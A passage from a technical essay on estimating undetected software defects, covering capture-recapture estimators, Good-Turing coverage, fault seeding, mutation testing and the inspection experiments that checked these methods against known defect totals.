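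Other assumptions give quite different results from the same counts. If the first two reviewers were independent over all the good papers, the total would be 54 × 54 / 18 = 162, of which 42 are missing. The log-linear model without a three-way term gives 12 × 30³ / 6³ = 1,500 missing papers, which is impossible because only 800 papers were left. The size of the collection rules out that assumption here, but a program has no such obvious limit on its number of defects.

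The lower limit can also be far too low to be useful. For the 100 defects of unequal difficulty, the lower limit is 2 remaining defects, which is valid but far below the actual 41. The limit is also unreliable for specialists with complementary skills, because the assumption behind it is false for them. Chang and Zhang concluded that only checking items the agents had passed over can show how many were missed without relying on assumptions about the agents. In their example, experts would need to read a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate the number of good ones to within 50 with 95 percent confidence.

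### False findings and missed matches

So far every item on the lists has been a real defect. A false finding usually appears on one list only, so it adds to the numerator of the Lincoln-Petersen formula without adding to the overlap. If A's list has precision q and B's has precision r, the lists are 1/q and 1/r times as long as they should be. With no shared false findings,

expected estimate = true total / (q × r)

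If both lists have 80 percent precision, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or 1.56. Lists of 25 and 20 real defects would grow to about 31 and 25 entries, and the estimated total would rise from 50 to 78. If one list is complete and free of errors, only the other's precision matters. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) used this special case in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* when testing the method on a computer-checked proof.

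False findings that both reviewers report can instead make the team underestimate how many defects remain. Suppose A and B both report the same 5 false findings in addition to their 25 and 20 real defects. The formula gives 30 × 25 / 15 = 50, the same as before. But the combined list now has 40 entries instead of 35, so the team would conclude that 10 defects remain rather than 15.

Errors in matching reports change the overlap. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes two kinds of error, false links between records of different things and missed links between records of the same thing. A missed link reduces the overlap and raises the estimate, while a false link does the opposite, so the two kinds of error can cancel out.

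Chao's estimate is even more sensitive, because it squares the number of singletons. If 2 of the 7 singletons in the crowdtesting example were false, the team would have 10 real bugs and an estimate of 16.25 instead of 24.25. If instead two singletons from different batches were the same bug described in different words, there would be 11 bugs, with 5 singletons and 3 doubletons. The estimate would then be 15.2, so missing that one match would have added about 9 bugs.

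When two inspectors' finds cannot be matched, a team with many separate pieces of work can still estimate the number of defects from how many each inspector reports on each piece, as Gadrich and Katriel (2017) showed in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. This works because both inspectors tend to report more defects on pieces that contain more. The estimated number of defects per piece is the product of the two inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance of their counts.

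In simulations with 10 defects per item and detection rates of 40 and 70 percent, 100 items gave an average estimate of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The method assumes that defects fall on items at random with the same average rate (a Poisson distribution). If some items have many more defects than others, the covariance is larger and the estimate is too low.

False findings can also hide the effect of unequal difficulty. In the example with 100 defects, each reviewer finds 50 real ones. If 80 percent of the entries on each list are real, the lists average 62.5 entries and the estimate becomes 62.5 × 62.5 / 41 = 95. This is close to the true total of 100, but only because two large errors offset each other. The team would have 84 entries on its combined list and would expect 11 more defects, when 41 real ones are still undetected. Removing the false findings would lower the estimate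 to 61.

### The chance of meeting an unseen defect

Singletons also provide an estimate of how likely the next observation is to reveal something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is new = singletons / observations

To see why, suppose we remove one observation at random from the data. The same defect will still appear among the rest unless that observation was a singleton. In the crowdtesting example, the 12 bugs account for 22 observations, counting each bug once per batch, and 7 of those observations are singletons. The estimated chance that another such observation would be of a new bug is therefore 7/22, or 32 percent.

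That figure doesn't determine how many bugs remain undetected. It could come from three bugs that each account for about 11 percent of observations or from 300 that each account for about 0.1 percent.

By a similar calculation, Chang and Zhang proved that if agents are interchangeable, the next one will on average find no more new items than the number of singletons divided by the number of agents so far. In their conference example, a fourth reviewer would add at most 90/3 = 30 good papers on average, although at least 150 are missing under their other assumption. Another reviewer may therefore find few new defects even when many remain. The limit does not apply to a new kind of agent, which may find things that the first three could not.

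In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed using the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to release software. They treated each test user's report as a random draw from the experience of all users, and described the share of singletons as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user encounters a defect that testing missed.

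On average, the estimate is slightly higher than the probability that the next observation concerns an unseen defect. Let pᵢ be the probability that an observation concerns defect i. After n observations, the expected value of the estimate is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, while the expected probability of meeting an unseen defect is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The second sum is slightly smaller because each term has an extra factor of 1 − pᵢ. The estimate can still be too low in the single sample a developer has when deciding on a release.

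The authors' own simulations show how often that happens. They used 20 bugs that users were equally likely to encounter:

| Observations | Average estimate | Average true probability | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 | 89% |

With 25 observations, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47 percent of samples. With 100 observations, shown in the last row, it held in 89 percent, but almost exclusively in samples that had already revealed all 20 bugs, where the true probability was zero. About 89 percent of samples had done so. If even one bug was missing, the true probability was at least 5 percent, and the estimate could reach that only with five or more singletons, while the average number was about 0.6.

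A usable upper bound would need a margin for sampling error. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mentioned published inequalities that supply one, but they left the margin out of their table.

Their claim about defects hidden behind other defects holds if the defect in front is also undiscovered, but it can fail once that defect is fixed. They argued that no more users can meet a hidden defect than reach the one in front of it, so the estimate already covers both. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 40 percent of test users and the developer fixes it. Those users now reach code they could never run before, and the old reports contain no information about what they will find there. They did specify that the estimate applies to the software in its current state and that developers should recalculate it as new reports arrive.

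The method also requires records of encounters with bugs, such as automatic crash reports. Ordinary bug trackers are unsuitable because most people who run into a bug never report it and maintainers merge duplicate reports. If every bug has exactly one entry, every bug is a singleton and the estimate is always 100 percent.

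## Experiments comparing planted faults with natural ones

A seeding estimate is off by a factor called the findability ratio, which is the detection rate for natural defects divided by the rate for planted ones. To measure this ratio, researchers need a program whose natural faults they already know, so they can compare how often the same search finds each kind. Most researchers who have tried this searched with software tests, because a computer can run thousands of tests on thousands of faulty programs. There is far less evidence about people reading code.

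The 1977 US Air Force report *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* contains no measurements comparing planted errors with natural ones. Its three models make different assumptions about how hard errors are to find, and the error counts in its examples are all invented. Rudner calculated that with 270 errors and two lists of 60, averaging three independent trials would cut the typical error of the estimate from 60 to 35, but had only a "general impression" that some errors are found quickly and others are hard to find. Rudner concluded that the formulas were accurate enough if the models' assumptions held, and left the practical questions to an experiment that a later report would describe.

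### Errors planted in 17 Pascal programs

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions directly. They took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job, and made simple changes to the text to produce 408 faulty programs with one planted error each. They measured how hard each error was to detect by its mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before the error shows.

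A summary of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that simple changes could produce errors that were extremely hard to find, and that the programs' own errors could be just as hard to find. It cites both results as support for the assumption that planted and natural errors are about equally difficult to find.

That conclusion is too strong, because Mills's formula requires planted and natural errors to have the same average detection rate, and two groups can cover the same range of rates with very different averages. Suppose a program has 20 planted and 20 natural errors. Each easy error causes a failure in one test out of 10, and each hard error in one out of 10,000. If 15 of the planted errors are easy but only 5 of the natural ones are, 1,000 random tests will find about 15.5 planted errors and 6.4 natural ones. Mills's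 formula then gives an estimate of about 8 natural errors instead of the actual 20.

Two other assumptions also failed. Errors of the same type varied in how hard they were to find, so planting some errors of each type does not guarantee a match with the natural ones. Occasionally a planted error also corrected one of the program's own errors, which reduced the number of natural errors the method was meant to estimate. Knight and Ammann planted only one error per program. Planting 20 in the same program would create many more chances for them to interfere with each other and with the natural errors.

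### Mutation testing

Simple changes to program text are easy to automate. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". A set of tests, or test suite, kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. Programmers grade their tests by the mutation score, which is the share of mutants killed and therefore a detection rate on planted defects.

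*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes the two hypotheses behind the method. The first is that competent programmers write programs that differ from correct ones by only small changes in the text. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch more complicated ones.

The chapter also works through a small program that converts line endings between computer systems. Its tests kill one of four mutants, a score of 25 percent. But one of the four behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it, and the correct score is one in three. No general procedure can identify all of these equivalent mutants. Leaving them in a seeding calculation understates the tests' detection rate and inflates the estimate of total faults. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72 of the other 90, the detection rate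 appears to be 72 percent instead of 80. If the tests also found 30 natural faults, the estimated total would be about 42 instead of 37.5.

A further test in the same example should have killed one of the surviving mutants but did not, because the original program failed the test in the same way as the mutant. One of the chapter's authors used the original program regularly and believed it was correct, but it contained a natural fault that hid the planted one.

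Testers can use mutants without assuming that they resemble real faults in number or difficulty. Each surviving mutant points to something the tests do not check, and the tester can add a test for it. For this reason, *Fault-Based Testing* recommends aiming to kill every mutant in a sample. A partial score is meaningful only if mutants represent the frequencies of actual faults, which the chapter calls an implausible assumption. Estimates of the remaining faults rest on the same assumption, and the chapter advises against putting much confidence in them, while allowing that such an estimate is "better than a seat-of-the-pants guess".

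### Mutants and real faults in a space program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared the detection rates of planted and natural faults, the two rates a seeding estimate depends on. Their main subject was Space, a 5,905-line C program developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 known real faults. They also used the Siemens suite, seven much smaller programs in which ten people had earlier planted faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible.

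A tool generated mutants of all eight programs by changing constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. The researchers then drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests for each program and recorded the share of faults and mutants that each suite detected. They discarded any mutant that no available test detected, assuming it was equivalent to the original.

| Program | Faults | Average share of faults found | Average share of mutants found | Ratio |
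|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 77% | 75% | 1.02 |
| Replace | 32 hand-planted | 67% | 93% | 0.72 |
| Printtokens | 7 hand-planted | 63% | 97% | 0.65 |
| Printtokens2 | 10 hand-planted | 93% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Schedule | 9 hand-planted | 66% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Schedule2 | 10 hand-planted | 63% | 96% | 0.66 |
| Tcas | 41 hand-planted | 79% | 90% | 0.88 |
| Totinfo | 23 hand-planted | 89% | 99% | 0.90 |

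Before rounding, the two rates for Space differed by 1.4 percentage points, so an estimate based on mutants would have averaged about 39 faults, compared with the 38 known faults. This is about as accurate as advocates of seeding could hope for, but the result comes from one program.

It is also an average over 5,000 suites, while a team normally has one. The suites for Space found between 53 and 97 percent of the real faults, but their mutation scores all lay between 65 and 82 percent. A team using those scores to estimate the remaining faults would have predicted at least 8 with the best suite, which missed one, and no more than 11 with the worst, which missed 18. Most suites were much closer to the average, with four fifths of them finding between 71 and 82 percent of the real faults.

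The hand-planted faults were harder to find than the mutants in all seven small Siemens programs. Andrews and colleagues concluded that they were also harder to find than real faults. A randomly chosen test had a 14 percent chance of detecting the average real fault in Space, compared with 3.5 percent for the average hand-planted fault in the Siemens programs. Better tests for Space would not explain this difference, since its mutants were, if anything, harder to kill than those of most of the Siemens programs.

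Much of the difference may come from how the experimenters chose the faults. The Siemens researchers rejected any suggested fault that 350 or more tests detected, which removed about 38 percent of the suggestions, and dropped another 18 percent as too hard to detect. The result therefore shows what happens when someone rejects the obvious faults, not that people in general plant faults that are too subtle. If the natural faults in Printtokens were as easy to find as its mutants, a team that planted the seven hand-made faults would overestimate the natural total by about half.

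The real faults in Space were also a selected group, because a fault could enter the comparison only after somebody had found it. The original researchers recorded 33 of them as corrected by developers during testing and use, and other researchers detected the remaining 5 later. The 38 exclude any faults that nobody has found, which are the ones a residual estimate is supposed to count. If Space contained 10 more faults, each of which only one suite in ten would detect, the average detection rate for real faults would fall from 77 to 63 percent, and the ratio from 1.02 to 0.84. Every comparison between planted faults and known natural ones has this weakness, which tends to make planted faults look more representative than they are.

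### Ranking tests and measuring a detection rate

Later studies used many more real faults but mostly addressed a different question, whether a test suite with a higher mutation score is also better at finding real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code for *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They could reproduce the fault with a test in 437 cases, and in 357 of those they could separate the fix from unrelated changes.

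For each fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. The exposing test killed additional mutants for 73 percent of the faults. For the other 95 faults, it killed no additional mutants, so the mutation score would have been the same whether or not the tests could detect the fault. The researchers thought stronger or new kinds of mutation could imitate 32 of these, including one in which the code searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. They saw no suitable kind of mutation for the remaining 63.

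Much of the connection between detecting mutants and detecting real faults came from tests that reached new code. Tests that exposed a real fault and ran previously untested statements killed an average of 28 additional mutants. Fault-exposing tests that only checked already tested statements more carefully killed an average of 2, and about 40 percent of them killed no additional mutants.

Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and the score predicted detection better than the share of statements a suite runs. The researchers did not remove equivalent mutants, explaining that they did not interpret absolute scores. Leaving these mutants in does not affect which of two suites scores higher on the same program, because the same unkillable mutants count against both, but it can distort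 an estimate of residual defects, which uses the absolute score.

Even the value of mutants for ranking test suites is in dispute. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues pointed out that larger test suites usually kill more mutants and find more real faults, whether or not the mutants resemble those faults. In four C and five Java programs, they found that the correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection became weak when they compared suites of the same size. Fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest added noise to the score. Suites with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size, so mutants remained a good guide for improving tests.

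Papadakis and colleagues also list a 2011 study by Namin and Kakarla that reused Space and its 38 faults and found only a weak correlation between the two detection rates. This is compatible with the close averages that Andrews and colleagues reported, because the two rates can agree on average over thousands of suites even when a suite's mutation score is a poor predictor of whether it detects more faults than average.

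Planted defects can also rank reviewers correctly but give wrong estimates of the number of natural defects. Suppose three reviewers catch 90, 80 and 70 percent of the planted defects but only 45, 40 and 35 percent of the natural ones. The ranking is the same for both kinds of defect, but every estimate of the natural total is half of what it should be. An organization could use this test to choose between reviewers, but would badly underestimate the remaining defects if it used the test to decide whether to release the work.

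Figures for the Siemens programs suggest that the ratio varies between programs, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant ratio of one half. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.94 across seven small programs, even with the same mutation tool and procedure. These ratios compare mutants with hand-planted faults rather than natural ones, so they only illustrate the problem. But a team that measured a ratio of 0.65 on one program and applied it to another where the true ratio was 0.94 would overestimate the number of faults by 45 percent.

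### Faults made to look real

One response is to plant faults that look more like natural ones. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, describe research that uses machine learning to do this. As their title indicates, similarity in the text of the code differs from similarity in how the program behaves. The results for Space and the Siemens suite already gave reason to distinguish the two. Mechanical changes to Space, which were not designed to look natural, were about as easy to detect as its real faults, whereas the Siemens faults were supposed to be realistic and seem to have been too hard to detect.

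Tests detect faults only through the program's behaviour, but a person or an AI model reading the code can also notice how it looks. If a tool deletes the statement that uses a variable, a reader may notice the leftover variable at once, even though no test fails. The close match in Space is therefore weak evidence about reviews done by reading the code.

Automatically planted security bugs can have the same problem. For example, a tool might make a program crash whenever four bytes of its input equal a particular value. A tester that tries random inputs has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the bug on each attempt. A tester that looks for such comparisons in the code and copies the value into the input will find it almost immediately. The planted bugs could be far harder to find than natural ones for the first tester and far easier for the second, so a findability ratio measured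 with one tester would be useless for the other.

Language models can now write planted faults on request, for example by adding a wrong loop condition to a working program. Varied faults are therefore easy to produce, but they are not equivalent to a coding agent's own mistakes. A model usually plants a fault by changing part of correct code, so the fault is likely to conflict with the comments, the tests or the surrounding code. An agent that misunderstood its task may have written code, comments and tests that agree with each other but are all wrong. A reviewer who looks for inconsistencies would therefore catch many more of the planted faults than of the agent's mistakes. The size of this difference would depend on the agent and the reviewer, and it cannot be determined from the experiments with mutants, which used neither.

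Just and colleagues' procedure could be used to plant natural faults instead of invented ones. They took the corrected version of each program and undid the fix, which put the original fault back. A team could do the same with its agents' mistakes that somebody discovered late, provided the new reviewers had not seen the fix. It would need many such mistakes, since fewer than a third of the 1,179 candidate fixes in the Java programs passed the checks. The planted faults would still all be ones that somebody had eventually found.

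## Inspection experiments in which the number of defects was known

Capture-recapture avoids the question of whether planted defects resemble natural ones, but its estimates still need checking against a known total. When researchers first applied the method to inspections at AT&T, nobody knew how many defects the designs contained, so the researchers could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. A better test uses a document whose defects are already known. Several people read it separately, and researchers compare the estimate from their finds with the actual number of defects.

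### Four requirements documents

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, made the first comparison of this kind with real software documents, and Briand and colleagues extended it in 2000. They reused readings from two experiments on reading techniques at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. The inspectors were software professionals with varying experience who read alone, without a prescribed technique, and held no meetings.

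| Requirements document | Pages | Known defects | Readers in the two experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated teller machine | 17 | 29 | 6 and 8 |
| Parking garage | 16 | 27 | 6 and 6 |
| Satellite ground software A | 27 | 18, later 15 | 6 and 7 |
| Satellite ground software B | 27 | 15 | 6 and 6 |

The defects occurred naturally. The first two documents were teaching examples, and their defects were mistakes the writers had made while writing them. NASA had found the defects in the satellite documents during later stages of development. Because the experimenters had a list of the real defects, false findings could not distort the estimates. Two people also merged reports that described the same defect in different places or different words.

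The organizers revised the documents between the two experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted them as eight. For each document, they formed every possible team of two to six inspectors (six inspectors make 15 different pairs, for example) and applied six estimators to the defects each team found. The 51 readings produced 139 pairs and 195 teams of four, but these teams overlap heavily, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate teams would. The researchers therefore ran their statistical tests on one average per document, giving eight data points.

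The estimators were judged on their relative error, the spread of their errors, and how often they produced no estimate. The relative error is the estimate minus the true total, divided by the true total, so an estimate of 20 for a document with 25 defects has an error of −20 percent.

### Results by number of inspectors

With two or three inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard, which was a median error of no more than 20 percent and no extreme overestimates. Nearly all the errors were underestimates. For pairs of inspectors, the median error was −36 percent for the simplest model, M0, −45 percent for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and −52 percent for the jackknife. An error of −52 percent would mean estimating 14 defects in the document that had 29.

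The jackknife is bound to do badly with two reviewers because it adds only half the number of defects that just one reviewer found to the total found, so its estimate can never exceed 1.5 times that total. A pair who found 10 of the 29 defects would estimate at most 15 overall, and so at most 5 remaining, when 19 actually remained.

With three inspectors, the jackknife's median error improved to −28 percent. With four or more, the estimators that allow for unequal difficulty had median errors between 5 and 16 percent, still mostly underestimates. Adding inspectors beyond four made little difference to the median. Briand and colleagues therefore advised against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it had been shown to work in the organization using it. They noted that Miller had obtained reasonable results from some models with three inspectors, possibly because the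 inspectors in that study found a different number of defects.

Small teams also left some estimators without an answer:

| Inspectors | Possible teams | No answer, maximum likelihood (Mt) | No answer, Chao (Mh) | No answer, jackknife (Mh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 139 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 211 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 195 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 27 pairs without an estimate, almost a fifth of all pairs, found no defects in common, although both members of each pair had read the same document.

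To see whether the number of defects mattered, the researchers drew random subsets of the known defects and repeated the estimates as if the document contained only those. Chao's estimators were considerably more accurate with 12 defects than with 6. Beyond 12, the median error hardly changed, although extreme overestimates became rarer.

An error of 16 percent in the estimated total can mean a much larger percentage error in the number of defects remaining, which is the number a manager wants. Suppose a team finds 20 of the 27 defects in the parking garage document. An estimate that is 16 percent too low gives a total of about 23, which leaves 3 defects instead of 7. This relative error grows as inspections find more of the defects, because the same error in the total is then a greater share of the defects that remain.

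The number of defects found is a baseline for judging the estimates. In one case from the NASA data, five inspectors found 13 of 15 defects. Treating 13 as the total would have given an error of −13 percent, which is within the range that the recommended estimators achieved. A low relative error for a large, thorough team may therefore be due more to how many defects the inspectors found than to the estimation method.

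### Reasons for choosing the jackknife

Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife for four or five inspectors. Allowing for differences in difficulty between defects clearly improved the estimates. With five inspectors, the average size of the error per document was 27 percent under M0 and 15 or 16 percent under the two estimators for Mh, the model in which only difficulty varies. The estimates improved little more when the model also allowed for differences in skill between inspectors. The researchers thought this might be because NASA's inspectors were all fairly capable, and warned that the result might not hold where companies use inspections to train junior engineers.

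The remaining candidates were the jackknife and Chao's estimator for the same model, and their errors did not differ significantly. Chao's estimator sometimes could not be calculated, because it divides by the number of defects that exactly two inspectors found, which can be zero. It also occasionally produced huge overestimates. With two inspectors, one of its estimates was 61 defects for a document with 15, and with three inspectors the worst estimate from any of the methods was 15 times the true total. The jackknife had neither problem to the same degree, although its errors were more widely spread than those of the maximum likelihood estimators. The researchers considered Chao's estimator a reasonable alternative when there were five or more inspectors.

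Vander Wiel and Votta had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier simulation, in which the jackknife tended to overestimate severely and the maximum likelihood estimator for Mt did better. They had simulated documents with 100 defects, whereas the NASA documents had at most 29. Briand and colleagues suggested that real inspections with few defects violate the models' assumptions more severely than simulated ones do.

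The comparison gives overestimates and underestimates of the same size equal weight. The researchers acknowledged that underestimates are probably more harmful in practice, since they let a poor document through. An organization that shared this view might accept a few absurdly high estimates from Chao's formula to get fewer low ones, because people can usually recognize the absurd ones.

### Correcting estimates with past errors

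If estimates are usually too low, one remedy is to scale them up by the average error in earlier inspections. Briand and colleagues tried this for teams of two and three. They corrected the estimates for each of the eight document versions using the median error from the other seven.

The corrected estimates looked good when pooled over all documents, but the correction did not work for individual documents. In the pooled results, the median error was close to zero, and with three inspectors more than half of the corrected estimates from M0 and the jackknife were within 20 percent of the true number of defects. Suppose, however, that experience suggests doubling every estimate, and two documents each contain 15 defects. If the uncorrected estimates are 5 and 12, the corrected ones are 10 and 24. The first is still much too low, and the second is further from 15 than it was before the correction.

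Multiplying an estimate by a factor k to correct for underestimation also multiplies its variance by k², so the variance increases most where underestimation is worst. For pairs using the jackknife, the correction increased the variance by a factor of 3.7.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a different correction. Their inspectors read an ordinary text containing 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The uncorrected estimates were too low, as theory predicts when some errors are easier to spot than others. The researchers then split the errors into two groups of more similar errors and made a separate estimate for each. The percentage filter, which put errors found by more than 40 percent of the inspectors in one group and the rest in the other, improved the estimates, but they were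 still too low. The extreme filter, which grouped together all the errors that only one inspector had found, led to overestimates.

This resembles planting defects by type, except that the groups come from the inspection results, so the estimate depends on where someone chooses to divide them. Singletons, the defects found by only one inspector, are especially difficult because a group of them has no overlap to estimate from.

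In *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (1998), Runeson and Wohlin set the extreme filter's parameters from experience and tested it on several C programs with between 16 and 35 defects. The filter gave significantly better results than the maximum likelihood estimator alone. In this experiment, however, the uncorrected estimates were consistently too high. The researchers attributed this to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects. An estimate cannot be lower than the number found, so after such a thorough inspection it can be only slightly too low.

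The two attempts at correction may have had different results because they drew on different kinds of past inspections. Runeson and Wohlin worked with several programs in one experiment, while Briand and colleagues had to predict the error for a satellite specification partly from documents about parking garages and cash machines. If a correction works only between similar documents and similar inspections, an organization would need known defect totals from its own work before it could use one. Even the direction of the error can change, as it did between the text and the C programs.

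### Fitting a curve to the finds

Wohlin and Runeson (1998), in *Defect Content Estimations from Review Data*, proposed dropping the capture-recapture models altogether, on the grounds that inspections do not satisfy their assumptions. In their detection profile method, each defect gets a bar whose height is the number of inspectors who found it. Sorting the bars from tallest to shortest produces a profile that slopes down to the right. A computer then fits a curve of the form

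inspectors who found defect x = A × e^(−bx)

and extends it beyond the last defect found. The estimated total is the last x at which the curve is at least 0.5. In one example A is 5.155 and b is 0.087, so the curve falls to 0.5 between the 26th and 27th defects, for an estimate of 26.

The method is easy to explain with a drawing and needs only a spreadsheet. It replaces the assumptions about inspectors and defects with one about the shape of the curve, which can be just as wrong. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, tested it on the four versions of the satellite documents. In the case where five inspectors had found 13 of 15 defects, at least two of them had found each of the 13. This overlap suggests that few defects remained, but the method estimated a total of 28, because the profile ended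 at a height of two and the fitted curve descended slowly to 0.5.

Their enhanced version used the exponential curve only if defects found by exactly one inspector were at least as common as those found by exactly two, those found by two at least as common as those found by three, and so on. Otherwise it fitted a straight line. This removed many of the worst overestimates, but the method still did not improve on capture-recapture. For pairs of inspectors its median error was zero, but the middle half of the errors spanned 60 percentage points and the largest was an overestimate of 233 percent.

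The researchers then combined the two methods, using the curve's estimate if the curve fitted the data closely and the jackknife otherwise. With four or more inspectors, the combination was about as accurate on average as the jackknife and had no extreme errors. But they had chosen the rule for what counted as a close fit from the errors in these same four document versions, so the test shows how well the rule works on the data used to choose it. They reported that the results changed little with a stricter or looser rule, and called for tests on data from other organizations.

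### Deciding whether to inspect again

None of these error measurements shows how often a team would make the wrong decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, pointed out that a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a team finds 20 of 30 defects and the organization requires inspections to find at least 57 percent. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20 percent too low, but the document passes with either total because 20 is more than 57 percent of both.

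They studied such decisions by computer simulation, with two inspectors and 30 defects. They varied the inspectors' skill, the number of hard defects and how hard those were, and simulated 1,000 inspections in each of the 48 resulting conditions. After each inspection, they compared the decision based on the estimate with the decision that the true total would have justified, and with the usual practice of never inspecting again. The 57 percent requirement was the average detection rate for code inspections in an earlier literature review.

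With two inspectors, most estimators failed too often to be useful. Chapman's form of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which always gives an answer, was the one recommended. The following table shows five of the 48 conditions, with the 57 percent requirement. The last column is the complement of the one before it.

| Chance that each inspector finds a defect | Share the pair found | Median error of Chapman's estimate | Right decision using the estimate | Right if always passing | Right if always reinspecting |
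|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% for all 30 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 48% for all 30 | 73% | −3% | 89% | 96% | 4% |
| 30% for all 30 | 51% | −13% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| 45% for 20, 5% for 10 | 50% | −33% | 22% | 12% | 88% |
| 72% for 10, 8% for 20 | 41% | −53% | 2% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

In the last row, the inspectors find most of the easy defects and few of the hard ones, about 12 of the 30 in all. The median estimate of the total is 14, so the inspection appears to have been very thorough. The estimate leads to the wrong decision in 98 percent of the simulations.

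The jackknife did no better than always passing the document in any of the 48 conditions. This is because its estimate of the total number of defects is at most one and a half times the number found, so the estimated detection rate is at least 67 percent and every document meets a requirement of 57 percent.

In their journal article on the study, El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) described Chapman's estimator as having relatively high decision accuracy and as better than never reinspecting. Averaged over all 48 conditions, decisions based on it were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for never reinspecting and 76 percent for always reinspecting. They were at least 70 percent accurate in only 8 conditions, and never reinspecting did at least as well in all 8. The researchers found the results "not fully satisfying" and noted that accuracy was often below 70 percent.

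These averages depend on the mix of conditions, which included many weak inspections, and they do not include the cost of inspecting again. An organization whose inspections are usually good would get different figures. But the estimate is meant to distinguish good inspections from poor ones, and with two inspectors it performed poorly at this in most of the conditions tested.

El-Emam and Laitenberger attributed their disagreement with the 1997 study to the wider range of conditions in a simulation, but the choice of comparison seems at least as important. In their simulation, the median error of Chapman's estimator was zero or negative in every condition and within 20 percent in only 16 of the 48, so the estimates were no better than the NASA data would suggest. They looked better because El-Emam and Laitenberger compared using them with never reinspecting. In *Defect content estimation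 for two reviewers*, Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues used data from real reviews and also described reliable estimates as difficult or even impossible to obtain with few reviewers.

### Larger groups and ten years of studies

Six to eight readers per document were too few to test large teams. Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008), in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates*, used data from 73 inspectors to study how many are needed for estimates within 5 to 20 percent of the actual number of defects. They also tried estimators that nobody had yet applied to inspections, and concluded that those based on sample coverage were more suitable than the jackknife.

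The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next bug found is a new one, and sample coverage is 1 minus that chance. In the earlier crowdtesting example the chance was 32 percent, so the coverage is 68 percent. Dividing the 12 known bugs by this coverage gives an estimated total of 17.6, and a further term raises the estimate if some bugs are much easier to find than others.

This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier recommendation. The NASA study did not include the sample coverage estimators that Walia and colleagues favoured, and a larger pool of inspectors provides more information about how much defects vary in difficulty.

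Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Most of the work evaluated estimators, and a majority of the studies recommended the jackknife. They also found that more experience of using the method in practice was needed. The majority for the jackknife is weaker evidence than it sounds, since three of the studies described here used the same NASA readings. Most researchers had also evaluated single estimates rather than ranges, which Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argued would be more informative in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

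The experiments most consistently found that the estimates were too low. Padberg (2002) reported an average error of 24 percent and tended to estimate too few defects. In one of his examples, the estimate changed as more reviewers joined and ended at 25, although there were 30 defects. The main exception is the experiment with C programs, in which the inspectors had missed almost nothing.

### How complete the known totals were

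The experiments used small documents with few defects. None of the NASA documents was longer than 27 pages, and in a document with 15 defects, one defect more or less changes the relative error by 7 percentage points. Biologists who test the same estimators usually simulate populations of 100 to 400 animals. Drawing subsets of 6 to 24 defects from the teaching documents showed how the estimators behave with fewer defects, but not how they behave in a large system with several hundred.

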